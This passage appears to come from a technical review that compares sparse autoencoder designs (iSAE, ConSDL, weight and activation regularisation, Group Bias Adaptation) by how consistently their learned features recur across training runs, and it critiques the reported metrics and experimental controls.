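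The isometry penalty takes almost no compute. The multi-step encoder reportedly adds 10–15% to training time, but the reported totals of about five hours, against four for TopK, suggest an increase closer to 25% unless rounding explains the difference. Memory could be a bigger obstacle. $S_{enc}$ has an entry for every pair of features, which is 17 million for this dictionary and would be 4.3 billion for one with 65,536 features. On the test of removing a spurious concept, TopK scored 0.38, iSAE 0.35 and iSAE-ME 0.29.

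### An independent test, and an SAE with no encoder

Choi and colleagues included the one-pass iSAE in their comparison on four models at matched sparsity. The iSAE's matched cosine averaged 0.77, slightly above TopK's 0.73, but its activation correlation was 0.43, against 0.69 for TopK. This lower correlation seems to contradict the gain in overlap on Pythia.

The low correlation may be an artefact of how it was calculated. In a separate table for one CLIP setting, Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.588 for iSAE and 0.499 for TopK. But iSAE's average over nine CLIP settings, apparently including that one, is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.06. One value among nine can hardly lie that far from the mean, so the two tables probably use different calculations. They may differ in how they treat signs. If a direction is reversed in the other run, its activation values also change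 sign, and a correlation that should be 1 becomes −1 unless the calculation corrects for the reversal.

Signed features also have a drawback in image models. When a probe could use only one feature to detect a class, iSAE scored 0.24 on CLIP and TopK scored 0.46. The probe ignored the sign, so a feature with a different concept for each sign would respond to both. When the probe could use five features and their signs, the two methods scored nearly the same.

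Choi and colleagues' own design, ConSDL, removes the encoder altogether. For each input, a solver looks for the best non-negative code for the current dictionary:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{f \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \lVert x - b_{dec} - W_{dec} f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

It then refits the sizes of the active values without the penalty to undo shrinkage. Training updates the dictionary while holding the code fixed. The L1 term also breaks ties like the one between the two descriptions of (1, 1), because the description using the near-copies has a total activation of 1.83 instead of 2.

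ConSDL averaged a matched cosine of 0.84 and an activation correlation of 0.78, both the highest in the comparison. This seems to conflict with the iSAE-ME result, where a more capable encoder lowered agreement. One difference is that the multi-step encoder has learned weights that can vary between runs, whereas ConSDL's code depends only on the input and the dictionary. ConSDL also had a small tuning advantage because, among settings within 15% of the target sparsity, Choi and colleagues kept the one with the best product of matched cosine and usable features, a choice that TopK doesn't offer.

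With 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long as TopK to train and 22 times as long to run.

Duplicate features can also inflate an agreement score, as an ablation of ConSDL shows. Several copies of an easily learned feature can each match a feature in another run, so the score counts the same feature several times. ConSDL penalises features that fire together and point in similar directions. Removing that penalty raised matched cosine on Pythia from 0.81 to 0.84, but about 3,200 of the 12,288 features were then near-duplicates. Merging duplicates under the loosest definition, a cosine of at least 0.6, lowered the score to 0.79. Stricter definitions lowered it less.

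### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a standard penalty on the size of the weights:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{enc}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{dec}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

The penalty on large weights is meant to narrow the choice among the many solutions that fit the data about equally well. Because the decoder columns have length one, their part of the penalty is constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights.

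In a TopK SAE this pressure can become self-reinforcing. A feature that rarely makes the top $k$ gets little gradient from the reconstruction error, so the penalty shrinks its encoder row, its pre-activations fall, and it makes the top $k$ even less often. This probably explains why only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived on Pythia-70M with $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$ and $k = 40$.

With the penalty, the fraction of surviving features that were strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number of shared features rose much less, from at most 330 to about 600. By the looser count, which requires only a decoder cosine above 0.7, the fraction rose from under 10% to about 50%, but the number may have fallen, from up to 1,600 to about 850. The penalty mostly removed features that didn't recur, and it may have removed some that did.

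The baseline was also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable on Pythia-70m, with a dictionary half the size and a similar $k$. An improvement on such a weak baseline may not carry over to a well-trained SAE.

The researchers suspect that the penalty works largely by producing a smaller dictionary, and smaller dictionaries agree better anyway. They didn't run the obvious control, an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features. They compared designs at equal $k$ and found that regularized SAEs often had some of the best trade-offs on SAEBench. However, they don't report reconstruction error alongside the agreement scores.

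The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an earlier experiment on images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live features from 1.7% to 22.5%, while the mean nearest-neighbour cosine over the dictionary fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

The paper also reports that regularized features are better for steering, which means adding a decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in the feature's label. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 attempts) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555). The totals differ because the researchers left out 115 of the 300 sampled regularized features, which had no valid label, while all 300 unregularized features had one. If the missing attempts count as failures, the regularized rate falls to 8.0% (72 of 900), and its difference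 from 6.3% could easily be chance. Someone who steers only with labeled features would still see the larger benefit.

### Penalising large activations

Delisle and Tan's penalty applies to features' activation values instead of their weights, and it doesn't empty the dictionary when tuned well. On GPT-2 it had a moderate effect on the dictionary as a whole, but among the 50 features whose removal most harmed next-token prediction, the shared fraction rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction barely changed, and the average number of active features went from 64.0 to 63.5.

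With the penalty, the number of tilted features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and the share with a match in another run rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty seems to have made different runs learn the same tilted features. This doesn't quite follow the theory, in which the penalty should favour a single feature along the first principal component over groups of tilted ones.

Delisle and Tan also tried changing only the starting weights, by placing one feature along the first principal component in every run. The shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the typical number of tilted features fell from 65 to one. The runs had only that direction in common at the start, so most of the new matches must have arisen during training. But reconstruction got worse, as unexplained variance outside the component rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

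### Setting how often each feature fires

Group Bias Adaptation, from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, controls sparsity through the encoder biases. It divides the features into groups, ten by default, with target firing rates spaced from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of any feature that fires more often than its target:

$$b_i \leftarrow \max(b_i - \gamma\,r_i,\; -1)$$

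Here $r_i$ is the feature's largest recent pre-activation and $\gamma$ is a small step size. If a feature fires on less than one token in a million, the method raises its bias instead. It doesn't adjust features whose firing rates are between that threshold and their target, so the targets act as upper limits. The encoder and decoder share their weights apart from a scale factor.

The different limits are meant to accommodate both common and rare concepts. The method also avoids the hard limit on active features that Gerasimov and colleagues blame for much of TopK's instability.

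On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 features, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed about as well as TopK at equal sparsity and better than an L1 penalty. Its features matched more closely across three runs with different starting weights than TopK's did, but L1's matched more closely still in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of features (about 200 or 33), ranked by how strongly or how selectively they fire. This excludes dead and weak features but gives little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.
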